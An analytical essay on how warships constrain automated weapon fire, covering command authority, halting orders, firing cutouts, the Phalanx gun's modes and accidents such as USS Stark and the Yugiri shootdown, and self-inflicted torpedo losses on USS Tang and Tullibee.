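# Human safety constraints on automated weapon fire control aboard warships

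## How a warship's weapons are controlled, and who may fire them

Fire control means tracking a target, aiming a weapon at it and ordering the weapon to fire. On a modern warship, sensors, computers and people share this work. The computers can aim guns, calculate where a missile will meet an aircraft, put several engagements (uses of a weapon against a particular target) in order and, in some modes, fire without further human action. Navies restrict firing through both equipment and procedures. Metal stops and electrical switches keep a gun from firing into its own ship, and some weapons will not launch until someone turns a key. Crews drill, follow rules for distinguishing enemy aircraft from airliners, and need officers' agreement before firing. Even so, missiles have launched in peacetime when nobody in command intended it, and crews have deliberately shot at aircraft that turned out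 to be civilian or from their own side.

Warships began using computers to control weapons because people were too slow for part of the work. Young (1992), in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*, describes the ships of the late 1940s as collections of separate weapons and sensors, which the crew coordinated by hand and by training. This was no longer enough for radar-directed anti-aircraft weapons, because radar and missile need constant correction against each other and only a computer could do the calculations in time. That change led to the US Navy's highly automated Aegis air defence system, which entered service on a cruiser in 1983. Young found that on most other American warships of the time, nobody tested the major components together until they were aboard. Young also counts the operators as part of the combat system, together with the equipment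 and the programs. For safety purposes that seems right, since a misread display can cause a wrong shot just as a broken relay can.

### One engagement, step by step

Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, sorts the parts of a combat system by whether they detect, control (identify and decide) or engage. Military writers also use a longer list of functions: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, looked for ways artificial intelligence might improve each function on that longer list.

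An example makes the sequence easier to follow. A US textbook for naval officers opens its first chapter, *Introduction*, with an invented night watch on a guided missile cruiser, about 300 nautical miles off a hostile coast. It is two in the morning. The tactical action officer, the watch officer to whom the captain may delegate authority to fire, is in the combat information center, the room where the crew watches sensor data and controls weapons. (Some navies call it the operations room.)

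A receiver picks up a radar signal from the direction of the coast. The equipment automatically compares the signal with a stored library of known radars and, almost instantly, shows a symbol and a bearing on a screen. The officer tells the captain, while a data link sends the information to the other ships in the group. Then the long-range search radar picks up a faint return on the same bearing, which gives the distance, and the receiver matches the signal to a type of attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles.

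The contact is now a track, the computer's record of one detected object. As Bath defines it, a track holds everything the combat system knows about the object: its position, velocity, class, type and, where applicable, whether it is friend or foe. Each track should match one physical object, but this is hard to achieve. The software has to assign every new radar measurement to an existing track, and objects flying close together, sudden turns or sensors with slightly different errors can all cause mistakes. How much to smooth a track is also a compromise, because heavy filtering gives steady speeds but handles turns poorly, while light filtering follows turns but makes the track jitter.

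Ships also exchange tracks, and ships built at different times use different rules to label and number them. One test of a good shared picture is therefore whether everyone has the same number, position and identity for the same aircraft. *Division Officer Training*, an undated US Navy information sheet, lists a tracking supervisor who oversees the air and surface trackers and the identification operator, and who is responsible for the accuracy of the computer's data.

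The next step is to identify the track as a threat or as something harmless, such as an airliner or a piece of debris. One aid is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't answer either. The crew therefore also uses whatever other evidence it has, such as radar emissions, course, height, radio calls and intelligence. The computer compares the sensor evidence with identification doctrine, a set of preset rules for what further evidence will settle an identity. Bath notes that current systems do little to combine background intelligence with the ship's own sensor data numerically, which presumably leaves much of the weighing to people. Identification also becomes more certain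 as the target gets nearer and the sensors collect more measurements, but waiting leaves the officer less time to act.

Once the crew has identified an aircraft, whether the ship may shoot depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a crew may use force and on whose authority. In the textbook scenario, the aircraft's radar switches from searching to tracking a single target. Under the rules in force, the officer takes this as hostile intent, a sign that a missile launch is coming. The equipment has detected only a change in a radar signal, and the officer has inferred the intent. The inference is correct in this scenario because the pilot is about to fire. Because the scenario includes no airliner or faulty transponder, it teaches the sequence well but does not show how often such inferences are right.

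Then the officer chooses a weapon, here a surface-to-air missile, and tells the team and the group's air defence commander. The software predicts an intercept point and calculates whether the missile can reach it. When several targets are in the air, the combat system also keeps a schedule of engagements, which changes as new targets appear and earlier shots take place. A weapons coordinator passes the tactical action officer's orders to the gun or missile teams, by voice or electronically.

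Consent to fire is a brief exchange in which someone reports that the system has locked on and the officer authorizes "batteries released". The combat system then sets up the missile in its launcher so that both work from the same clock and coordinates, and ignites the motor. Control after launch depends on the type of missile. Bath describes some that fly on their own, some that receive fresh target data from the ship, and some that need steering commands. A safety design should not rely on recalling a missile, so the last dependable human act comes before ignition.

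The sensors keep tracking the target after the ship fires. In the textbook, the ship's radar shows the aircraft falling into the sea, and the aircraft's own radar signal stops. Somebody still has to judge whether this means the shot succeeded, because the ship may need to fire again.

### The captain and the tactical action officer

The captain is responsible for every step in controlling and firing the ship's weapons. US Navy Regulations, in the chapter *The Commanding Officer*, make this responsibility absolute, with narrow exceptions. A captain may delegate authority to subordinates but remains responsible for what they do with it.

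The U.S. Navy's (2012) manual of standard organization makes the tactical action officer the captain's representative for defending the ship and using its weapons, but that officer may direct weapons only "when authorized by the commanding officer". According to *Division Officer Training*, captains designate these officers in writing and usually give them authority to release weapons. The extent of that authority varies from ship to ship. *Battle Orders*, a guide for captains drafting their own standing instructions, leaves each captain to decide how much latitude to give the tactical action officer, so who may fire a particular American warship's weapons depends on that ship's orders.

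Other officers can check the tactical action officer. If the captain is absent in an emergency, the executive officer (the second in command) may direct the tactical action officer. The executive officer may also relieve the tactical action officer, and must do so if it seems necessary, but must then promptly inform the captain. The officer of the deck, who runs the ship from the bridge, must decline any tactical order to manoeuvre that would put the ship in immediate danger, and must tell the captain at once.

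How many people are involved between a radar contact and a shot also depends on the ship's state of readiness. In ordinary peacetime cruising, which the U.S. Navy calls Condition IV, nobody mans the weapons. In Condition III, which can last for long periods, the crew mans a limited number of weapons, enough to meet an urgent attack while everyone else runs to their stations. At general quarters, or Condition I, the crew mans every station. A surprise attack is most likely to come when only part of the team is in place.

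### Anyone may stop the guns

Firing requires authority, but anyone who sees a dangerous condition can order a stop. In *Standard Phraseology*, an information sheet for US gunnery officers, that order is "Silence". Everyone who hears it freezes, and the senior person present takes charge until the danger is over and the supervisor calls "Carry on". The *Summary* that closes the gunnery chapter of a seamen's manual gives the same rule for any member of a gun or magazine crew, so even a junior sailor handling ammunition can halt the whole mount.

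The other halting orders differ in what happens to the aim:

- "Check fire" stops the guns while the crew keeps tracking and keeps the firing solution (the calculated aim), ready to resume.
- "Cease fire" stops the guns and drops the firing solution, though tracking goes on.
- "Hold fire" tells the crew not to open fire, or to stop, while keeping the solution. Crews use it when they are unsure what the target is, or when nobody has yet designated it as a target.

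Sources differ on who may lift a "check fire", the order to halt firing. In the gunnery officers' sheet, an order to commence firing cancels it. In *Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, from the manual of a naval gunfire simulator, anyone may call the halt, and the person who called it must be the one to cancel it. I think the simulator's rule is safer, because the person who saw the danger is the one who knows whether it has passed.

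Gun crews also post checksight observers, who look along the line from gun to target. They report "clear" when nothing is there, "on target" when they see only the intended target, and "foul" when anything else is in the way. These safeguards suit guns, which fire repeatedly and leave time for someone to call a halt. With a single missile, the halt must come before launch, so it helps only if somebody knows that the system is about to fire.

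### Manual, automatic, and the person in or on the loop

The mode determines how many of these human acts remain. In manual operation, a person orders each step, although computers still do the calculations. In semi-automatic operation, the software runs the engagement up to the point of firing, then waits for a person to consent. In automatic operation, a person switches the mode on and sets its conditions, and the software goes from detection to firing on its own. Aegis, for instance, has modes in which the crew authorizes firing in advance by entering rules.

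Engineers and lawyers describe the same difference by saying that a person is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot fire unless that person acts, and "on the loop" when it will fire unless that person stops it. If the person does nothing, perhaps from confusion or because a screen has frozen, the weapon fires only in the second case. US policy calls this second kind of weapon an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

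The Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), still in force as the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), grades software in a similar way, though without referring to loops. Past records give engineers little help in estimating how likely software is to fail, so the standard has them assess how much control it has over dangerous hardware. Software is "autonomous" if nothing can detect a fault and intervene in time. It is "semi-autonomous" if independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene, which is close to having a person on the loop. A lower grade covers software whose commands need another "control entity" to complete them, which is close to having a person in the loop, though the standard also requires redundant protection against faults.

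Under this scheme, software that only displays information can still count as semi-autonomous if an operator must act on the display at once and an error would let a mishap happen. Where a failure could kill someone, the Department of Defense requires analysis of the code itself for software in the two highest grades, but not for software that needs another party to complete its commands, for example by consenting to them. This lighter requirement makes sense only if the person giving consent has the time and information to refuse.

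### Accidents and mistakes

The Spectator's *The philosophical puzzles of the British Socrates* retells two stories that the philosopher J. L. Austin used to distinguish mistakes from accidents. In the first, a man sets out to shoot his own donkey and makes the mistake of shooting his neighbour's, which he took for his own. In the second, he aims at his own donkey, but it moves as he fires and he kills his neighbour's by accident.

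Austin's man meant to fire both times, so naval weapons need a slightly different distinction between accident and mistake. An accidental firing is one that nobody intended, while a mistaken firing is intentional but at the wrong target. The Naval Safety Center's *Afloat Weapons Negligent Discharges* covers nine accidental firings, involving weapons from machine guns to five-inch guns and a Standard Missile, none of them in the heat of battle. The best-known mistaken firing came in 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

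Some firings are hard to classify as accidental or mistaken. If a sailor presses a real firing key believing the system is in training mode, the firing is accidental, because the sailor meant to press the key but not to launch anything. If someone switches on an automatic mode and it fires at a friendly aircraft that meets its conditions, the firing is best called mistaken, because a person intended the weapon to fire at anything that met those conditions. If a fault makes the weapon fire outside its conditions, the firing is accidental.

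### Three kinds of constraint

The safeguards on a warship's weapons work in three ways, and each leaves a different gap.

| Constraint | Examples | What it can stop | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical: makes a dangerous shot impossible | A firing cutout, which stops a gun firing when it points at its own ship or into a forbidden sector; an interlock, which blocks an action until stated conditions hold | A shot in a forbidden direction or from an unsafe state, whatever anyone wants | A well-aimed shot at the wrong target |
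| Permission: requires a person's consent | A key or switch; the captain's authorization; a hold fire order | A launch that no authorized person wants | A launch that an authorized person wants for a bad reason |
| Judgment: depends on deciding what the target is | IFF; identification doctrine; rules of engagement | A deliberate shot at an airliner or a friend | A shot that nobody decided to take |

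Real devices often combine an interlock with a permission. A key switch wired into a firing circuit physically prevents launch until somebody turns it, and turning it gives permission. An interlock may also exist only in software, in which case it is as dependable as the code.

A Department of Defense standard ranks safeguards by effectiveness. Designing the hazard out comes first, followed by changing the design to reduce it, adding engineered devices, and providing warnings. Procedures and training come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone where a mishap could kill or seriously injure people. A programme cannot record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training or doctrine. By this ranking, physical constraints are the strongest safeguards, while permission and judgment rely heavily on the weakest category. Accidental firing is easy to guard against physically,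 because a circuit can stay open until someone closes it. But a missile that can reach a bomber can also reach an airliner at the same height, and no mechanical stop can block one shot while allowing the other. Preventing mistaken firing therefore depends on the crew's judgment and the quality of the information on their screens.

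## Guns: firing cutouts and the automatic Phalanx

A deck gun can turn far enough to point at its own ship. When it does, the firing cutout breaks the firing circuit but leaves the barrel free to move, so the gun can follow an aircraft behind the mast and resume firing on the other side. Because it requires no human decision, the cutout is about the simplest automatic constraint on a ship's weapons. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can search, track and fire by itself, is much more automated, and a cutout addresses only a small part of the danger it creates.

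### A map of the ship, cut in metal

*Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, a mid-twentieth-century American textbook on Gene Slover's US Navy Pages, describes the firing cutout used on most guns outside the big turrets. Its main part is a round metal plate called a profile cam, which turns through the same angle as the gun. A pin resting on the plate slides towards the centre as the barrel rises and towards the rim as it drops, so each direction in which the gun can point corresponds to one spot on the plate. Machinists cut away the metal at the spots where firing is safe and leave the rest raised. When the pin rides up onto the raised metal, it pushes a lever that breaks the firing circuit.

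The cam therefore stores a lowest safe elevation e(b) for each bearing b, measured from the ship's bow, and the gun can fire only while its barrel is elevated above e(b).

Each gun position on deck has different obstructions around it, so nobody can cut the cam until the gun is aboard. Shipyard workers put a boresight (a small telescope) in the barrel and, at each bearing, note the lowest elevation that clears the structure. They plot these points on a printed sheet, copy the curve onto a blank plate and send the plate for machining. Each barrel of a twin mount gets its own cam, so one barrel may stop firing a few degrees before the other as the mount swings towards an obstruction.

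The curve also needs a margin. For guns of five inches and above, the extended line of the bore had to clear fixed structure by at least one calibre, the width of the bore. The rapid-firing 40-millimetre gun needed eight degrees because it kept firing briefly after the cutout operated.

The Bureau of Ordnance, which set these rules, wanted the widest possible field of fire, so it had the yards cut the cams for a ship cleared for action, with the handrails down and the boats and lockers stowed. A cutout made this way did not protect a boat that the crew forgot to move, a sailor standing too close to the blast, or the aerials and rigging. Crews planned peacetime practice around the aerials and rigging, and accepted damage to them in wartime. On most turret guns of six inches and above, the cutout broke only the electrical firing circuit. The gun could still fire by percussion, and a lamp was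 the crew's only warning not to fire it.

The textbook mentions numerous incidents in which ships hit themselves and blames the crews for all of them, because they had cut the cams badly, let them slip out of line or neglected the mechanism. That seems a little harsh, since a failed cutout looks exactly like a working one until the gun fires. To catch such faults, the crew connects a voltmeter across the cutout switch with the gun unloaded and completes the firing circuit. The meter should show a voltage while the gun points in a safe direction and drop to zero when the gun enters a danger zone. The crew repeats this at many points around the edge of the zone. Any voltage inside a danger zone means a faulty switch, plug or cable, which the crew must repair at once.

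Crews of later five-inch guns made a similar check before each peacetime firing, according to a Navy information sheet hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. They put an empty test case in the breech and pointed the gun into several unsafe zones while someone in weapons control closed the firing key. A lamp marked "firing zone not clear" had to light each time. They then turned the gun to a safe bearing and fired a primer, the small charge that ignites the propellant, to confirm that the firing circuit worked. A knowledgeable officer witnessed specified tests, the department head signed, and the captain approved. In combat, crews did as much of this as time allowed.

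### What else the firing circuit tests

*Firing Cutouts*, from a Navy training manual, describes a typical electronic circuit that checks the gun's direction, whether the breech is fully closed, and whether the loading gear is clear of the parts that recoil. Firing voltage passes only when every condition is met. These conditions cover the gun and the ship around it, but not what the gun is aimed at.

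Written precautions cover some of the remaining hazards. An appendix to *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* reprints the Navy's 1948 rules, many of which protect the gun's own crew. Before anyone moves a power-driven mount in ordinary conditions, a safety watch must report the area clear. Crews may drill only with drill ammunition and may load live rounds only to fire them. If a gun fails to fire, they must assume the charge may still go off late. They keep the barrel pointed in a safe direction and normally wait 30 minutes after the last attempt to fire before opening the breech. In action, the captain can shorten the wait. A hot gun needs different treatment because its heat may set off the round.

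Crews must stop firing a gun if anything other than the designated target, including friendly ships and aircraft, is in danger anywhere along the shell's path. This rule can protect a neighbouring ship as well as a cutout protects the bridge, but only if a person notices the danger and stops the gun in time.

### Nine negligent discharges

The Naval Safety Center identified nine accidental firings in three years of near-miss reports from the surface fleet. In each case, the circuit worked but the procedure failed. The firings happened while crews were changing a weapon's state of readiness, doing planned maintenance or running a scheduled firing exercise, all of which have detailed written procedures. The weapons had ranges of 2 to 15 nautical miles, so a stray round could have reached people well out of sight.

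In some cases a weapon fired unintentionally because someone had skipped a published step or did not know it. The Center warns in particular about people who take a wrong step while trying to "fix" something. In other cases the crew meant to fire, but a last-minute setting or command had moved the weapon off target and nobody confirmed the aim again. Some crews fired before they had final authorization.

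Hurry contributed to several of the nine, usually because of poor planning or a deadline the crew had set itself. The Center warns that if a maintenance card allows two and a half hours for a job and the team routinely finishes in 45 minutes, something is probably missing. It also advises crews to check people's qualifications, allow spare time, let safety observers stop the work without hesitation, and switch to plain language when the standard calls stop making sense.

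The Center traces all nine to personnel error and notes that the weapons worked as designed. But the design also left room for such errors. A gun's firing circuit can confirm that the breech is shut and that the ship's own structure is out of the way, but it has no input for the safe bearing chosen for an exercise or for whether the crew is only doing maintenance. Those limits depended on people's memory and on checklists, the kind of safeguard that the Department of Defense ranks last.

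### Phalanx and its modes

The Phalanx Close-In Weapon System is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun with its own search and tracking radars. Early versions fired 3,000 rounds a minute and later ones fire 4,500. The US Navy bought it to destroy any missile that comes within about a mile of the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*, published after the attack on the frigate USS Stark. The argument for letting the gun open fire automatically is that a missile at that distance is seconds from impact.

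Broadly, the crew can set the gun to one of three modes. In stand-by, it has power but will not engage anything. In manual, according to officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, its radar tracks targets and should sound an alarm, but the gun does not fire on its own. In automatic, it fires at whatever its computer classifies as a threat.

The main human control is therefore the choice of mode, which somebody may make long before any target appears. After that, a person can order the gun to hold fire or take it out of automatic. This supervision "on the loop" is weak because the gun fires so fast. At 3,000 rounds a minute, or 50 a second, an operator who takes two seconds to react will stop it after about 100 rounds. The captain may also have to turn the ship to give the gun a clear arc, because it cannot fire through the ship's superstructure.

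### Three accidents

On 11 October 1989, the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso and the amphibious assault ship USS Iwo Jima were holding a routine gunnery exercise in the Atlantic, about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Fire from the El Paso's Phalanx hit the Iwo Jima, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor. According to the usual account, the gun had already hit a target drone and fired again at the falling wreckage, with the Iwo Jima beyond it. This account is weaker evidence than an inquiry would be, and it omits the gun's mode. If it is right, the gun was tracking the object it was supposed to track, and the failure was that nothing accounted for what was behind that object.

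In the second case, the Phalanx was clearly in automatic mode. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. When the Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar, the Jarrett's Phalanx fired a short burst at the chaff. In the Pentagon's account, GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. Three bounced off, and one went through thin metal and a guest berth. Nobody was hurt. The rounds had lost most of their energy, but they had flown well past the gun's intended range of about a mile.

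Accounts differ on when this happened. GulfLINK places the burst during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm anti-ship missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it during a second alert that afternoon, after the Gloucester had left. Another British ship had seen smoke ashore and warned of a missile, but the smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. The second version fits better with the official ship history, Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, which describes the 4.52 a.m. Silkworm attack in detail but mentions no Phalanx burst. It also makes the accident more troubling, because there was no missile and the only thing in the air for the gun to shoot at was a friendly ship's decoy.

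GulfLINK calls the burst a malfunction, "for some reason", but chaff is designed to look like a target on radar, and a gun that fires at something resembling a target is arguably doing what its crew switched it on to do. By the distinction drawn earlier, the burst would then be more a mistaken firing than an accidental one. If so, repairing a faulty part would not prevent another such burst, but a rule about using chaff near a ship whose gun is in automatic might. The War Zone also reports, however, that the Missouri's crew had switched its own four Phalanxes to automatic during the morning attack and that none of them fired.

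The third accident involved a person's order. On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was exercising with the US Navy about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. An American A-6E Intruder attack aircraft flew past at 700 feet, towing a radar-reflecting target about six feet long. The crew was supposed to identify the aircraft and then find and shoot the target. Instead the Phalanx locked on to the aircraft and shot it down, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes.

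The Japanese inquiry found that the gunnery officer had ordered the ship to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for not catching the error, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). Early suspicion had fallen on a mechanical fault. The report does not give the gun's mode, but an order to fire suggests that a person had to start the engagement, although the gun then selected the wrong target.

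The two governments disagreed about how far the target was behind the aircraft, which affects how easy the error was to make. American officials said 2.5 miles, while a Japanese defence official said the cable was 100 metres long. The aircraft was flying at 340 knots, so at the American distance the target was roughly 25 seconds behind it, long enough for the crew to let the aircraft pass and check before firing. At the Japanese distance, the gap was a little over half a second. If the Japanese official was right, no crew could have timed the order safely, and much of the blame belongs to whoever planned the exercise.

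Japan temporarily banned live ammunition in exercises. Since then, Phalanx mounts have gained infrared and optical cameras that point along the barrel, so an operator can see what the gun is aiming at. The cameras also let the gun engage surface targets. The War Zone does not link them specifically to the Yugiri incident, but they address that kind of mistake if an operator has time to look. The accounts of the El Paso and Jarrett accidents record no change to the gun or the rules for using it.

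### Why a cutout does not protect the ship next door

A cutout would not have prevented any of these accidents. It sets a fixed minimum safe elevation for each bearing from the bow, which works because the bridge is always in the same place relative to the gun. A fixed cam cannot have a notch for a neighbouring ship, because that ship's relative position changes. The Missouri might be on the Jarrett's beam at noon and astern an hour later.

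Engineers could write the same rule in software, with a forbidden sector that follows each friendly ship as it moves. The sector would be only as accurate as the tracking of that ship. It would also have to reach much further than a cutout does, since the Jarrett's rounds hit things two to three miles away. Each friendly ship or aircraft would also block part of the gun's field of fire, and in a close formation a missile might well approach through one of the blocked sectors.

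Ships otherwise rely on the 1948 rule that a gun must stop firing if its line of fire endangers friendly forces. The rule depends on the gun being slow enough for somebody to notice the danger and shout. When a gun is in automatic mode, people have to take the equivalent precaution earlier, when the crew chooses the mode and when the force commander decides how far apart the ships should sail and who may launch chaff.

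### USS Stark: the gun in stand-by

These three accidents killed one person. Keeping the gun switched off unless the crew is sure of a threat could prevent such accidents, but the attack on USS Stark shows that it can also leave a ship open to missile attack.

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the frigate Stark was patrolling alone in the Persian Gulf when an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at it. Both hit, and the Stark never fired a weapon. The attack killed 37 sailors and wounded 21, according to the naval historians Hunt and Arevalo (2022). Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated for the Navy, and his report, released in redacted form by the U.S. Navy (2018), reconstructs the last minutes before the missiles hit.

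The crew detected the aircraft eleven minutes before the first impact. The tactical action officer expected it to pass harmlessly, and the watch began collecting data for a routine report. The technician who operated the Phalanx had gone to the toilet shortly before, without telling the tactical action officer, and was still away when the missiles struck. Six minutes before impact, a sailor asked permission to radio a standard warning to the aircraft. The tactical action officer told him to wait. Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship. Nobody noticed for another two minutes, and by then the first missile was in the air.

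Then several things went wrong almost at once. An officer called the captain's cabin and got no answer. The weapons control console was unmanned, and the ensign sent to operate it had to ask the executive officer to get out of the chair. A lookout shouted that a missile was inbound, but the warning reached only a sailor on a telephone headset in the combat information center, not the tactical action officer.

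The investigation found that the Phalanx stayed in stand-by throughout. The captain told reporters that it was in manual, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* says the crew put it into stand-by only a minute before impact. The investigation is the better source because investigators took testimony from the crew in formal hearings. All three accounts agree that the gun was not in automatic.

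Nobody can be sure whether automatic mode would have saved the Stark. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that nothing showed the gun was unable to fire, although a miswired part had occasionally made it fail one of its routine tests. The ship's heading raises a larger doubt. The missiles came in 30 degrees to the left of the bow, close to the limit of the arc the Phalanx could cover, and the Stark never turned to give its weapons a clear shot. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's analysis, the gun might have stopped both missiles if the crew had selected automatic and also turned the ship broadside. The limit on the gun's arc, which protects the ship from its own fire, left a gap that only a person who recognized the threat could have closed by changing course.

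The rules of engagement allowed self-defence and stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Several smaller restraints held the crew back, most of them reasonable at the time. Iraq was close to being a partner, its aircraft flew near American ships every day, and the Navy worried about shooting one down by mistake. The operator of the ship's radar-warning equipment had turned off its audible missile alarm because it sounded too easily and distracted him from other work. The crew had also weakened the ship's defences by not firing the Phalanx for training or calibration since 22 March, partly because they misunderstood a safety rule and believed they could fire it only in an area approved for gunnery.

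The destroyer USS Coontz had met the same threat three days earlier. When an Iraqi fighter came within 39 miles, the destroyer's crew radioed for identification, turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The aircraft never turned towards the ship, and the crew did not fire. One encounter proves little, but it shows that a crew can prepare weapons without firing them. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Stark's captain and tactical action officer received reprimands and left the Navy.

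### USS Gravely: the last mile

On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx in the Red Sea to shoot down a cruise missile that Houthi forces had fired from Yemen. The missile had come within a mile of the ship, but nobody was hurt. American destroyers had been stopping such missiles at eight miles or more, according to officials quoted in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, and this was the first time in the campaign that a ship had needed the gun.

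A defence official confirmed the event for Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) but would not explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile earlier. The Navy has not disclosed which mode the gun was in. The case shows that a close-in gun can save a modern ship after the outer defences fail, but not that automatic mode saved this one. A crew that had left the gun in stand-by would have had very little chance to correct that in the few seconds left.

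Warships still need guns at short range. In June 2025 the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner, on missile-defence duty off Israel, fired its five-inch gun at an attack drone that had come too close for its missiles to engage (Naval News, *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel*, 2026).

The difference between one death and 37 does not show that automatic is the safer setting, because nobody has published how many hours these guns have spent in automatic without incident, and the Stark might have been hit anyway. The circumstances are more informative. The El Paso and the Jarrett were sailing near friendly ships, and the Yugiri had a friendly aircraft overhead by arrangement, while the Stark was alone. The fighter that attacked it had seemed likely to pass about four miles away, well beyond the reach of a gun designed to work within one mile, so putting the Phalanx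 in automatic would have added little risk of shooting down an Iraqi aircraft by mistake. The crew would still have had to consider helicopters, including any of their own. But the fear of hitting a friend, though a reason for caution with the ship's long-range missiles, was a poor reason to leave the short-range gun in stand-by.

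## Torpedoes that turn back on the submarine

A firing cutout protects a ship from its own gun because a shell goes roughly where the barrel points. A torpedo steers itself after launch, so pointing the tube in a safe direction is not enough. If the rudder jams or the gyroscope that keeps it on course fails, the torpedo can circle back and hit the vessel that fired it. Such circular runs sank one American submarine in the Second World War and probably a second.

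### USS Tang and USS Tullibee

On the night of 24 October 1944, USS Tang was on the surface in the Formosa Strait, attacking a Japanese convoy close to the Chinese coast. According to ibiblio's *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, a transcription of the US Navy's damage report, the crew had left a transport stopped in the water and had two torpedoes remaining. They withdrew to 10,000 yards from the escorts and spent about an hour checking both torpedoes. They pulled each one partly out of its tube, inspected the gyroscope and saw that the steering gear moved freely. Then they went back to finish off the transport.

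The captain, Commander Richard O'Kane, aimed the whole submarine so that neither torpedo would have to turn after leaving its tube. The first ran straight towards the transport, about 900 yards away. The second swung sharply left as soon as it left the tube. It broke the surface, and the men on the bridge followed its glowing wake through half a circle. They recognized the fault almost at once, and O'Kane ordered emergency speed and tried to swing the submarine clear. The torpedo hit the port side near the stern about 20 seconds after launch. According to the damage report, the manoeuvre only made it strike farther aft.

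Seventy-eight men died and nine survived, according to the history site Cold War Boats. The stern sank to the bottom, 180 feet down. About 45 men gathered in the forward torpedo room, but fire, smoke and bad air weakened them. Only thirteen got out through the escape trunk, a small chamber that the crew floods before swimming out, and five of them lived. The other four survivors came from the bridge and the conning tower, the compartment just below it. A Japanese escort picked up all nine, and they spent the rest of the war as prisoners.

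O'Kane wrote his account from memory about a year later, but he had watched the torpedo turn, so there is little doubt about the cause. The evidence for USS Tullibee is thinner. Navy Department Library's *Tullibee (SS 284)* relies on C. W. Kuykendall, a gunner's mate and the only survivor among the 80 men aboard. On the night of 26 March 1944, north of Palau, the submarine made several runs at a large transport in squally weather. The escorts had detected the submarine and dropped 15 to 20 depth charges. The crew still could not see the target when they fired two torpedoes from 3,000 yards. A minute or two later an explosion shook the boat, and Kuykendall, who had been on the bridge, found himself in the water.

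Kuykendall did not report seeing a torpedo come back, but he was sure that one had hit Tullibee because the crew knew the range and bearing of the escorts, which in his view ruled them out. His inference is reasonable, but it is the account of one man who had been knocked unconscious. The Tang damage report appropriately cites only "evidence to indicate" that Tullibee was lost in the same way.

### Arming distance and turn limits

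Tang's torpedo had a safeguard against exploding too close to the submarine. As the torpedo moved forward, the water turned a small propeller, which drove gears that armed the warhead. At the torpedo's rated speed of 29 knots, this took about 200 yards, or 12 seconds. This minimum run protects the submarine if the torpedo hits something just outside the tube. It did not protect Tang because the torpedo had run for 20 seconds, or about 325 yards, by the time it came back.

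A longer arming run of 400 yards would probably have left the warhead harmless when it reached Tang, and the crew could still have attacked the transport at 900 yards. But if Tullibee's torpedo ran for a minute at the same speed as Tang's, it covered nearly 1,000 yards. An arming run longer than that would have made torpedoes useless at short range, and Tang had fired at ships only 600 to 700 yards away earlier on the night it was hit. Distance is a crude test because a torpedo on a wide circle can run as far as one on its way to a target.

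Direction of travel is a much better way to distinguish a torpedo that is turning back from one that is running normally. When the Navy wrote its report on Tang, its Bureau of Ordnance was developing an anti-circular-run device. Such devices generally compare the torpedo's heading with its intended course and shut it down if it turns too far back towards the firing vessel. A torpedo keeps gaining distance in its original direction until it has turned 90 degrees from its launch course, so it must turn further than that to return to its starting point. If the submarine is following behind, the angle needed to hit it is slightly smaller. Had Tang's torpedo turned steadily through a full circle in 20 seconds, it would have passed 90 degrees after about five, well before the warhead armed.

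But the device needs a reliable measure of heading. If it takes its heading from the same gyroscope that steers the torpedo, and that gyroscope has failed, the torpedo may circle while the device shows a straight course. A separate sensor avoids this, but it adds another part that can fail and stop a working torpedo.

Limiting turns is harder with homing torpedoes, which have to turn to find and follow a target. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes an early attempt to solve this problem in the Mark 35, an American torpedo built shortly after the war. It had an anti-circular feature to keep it from turning back on the launching vessel, but it also searched for targets by circling to the left or right. The crew therefore set a course and distance for it to run before it began to search. The torpedo had no reason to turn round during that first run, so a strict limit on turning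 would not interfere with it. Once the search began, turning was normal, and safety depended more on the torpedo's distance from the vessel.

The Mark 35's crew could also set upper and lower depth limits for the torpedo's search. With an upper limit set, a torpedo hunting a deep submarine should not climb to attack a friendly ship on the surface. A submarine is also safer from its own torpedo if it stays outside the depth limits. Before such settings were common, some crews had to rely on getting out of the way. The German U-boat command twice told captains to dive deep after firing one type of homing torpedo in case it came back, a procedure every captain had to remember in the middle of an attack.

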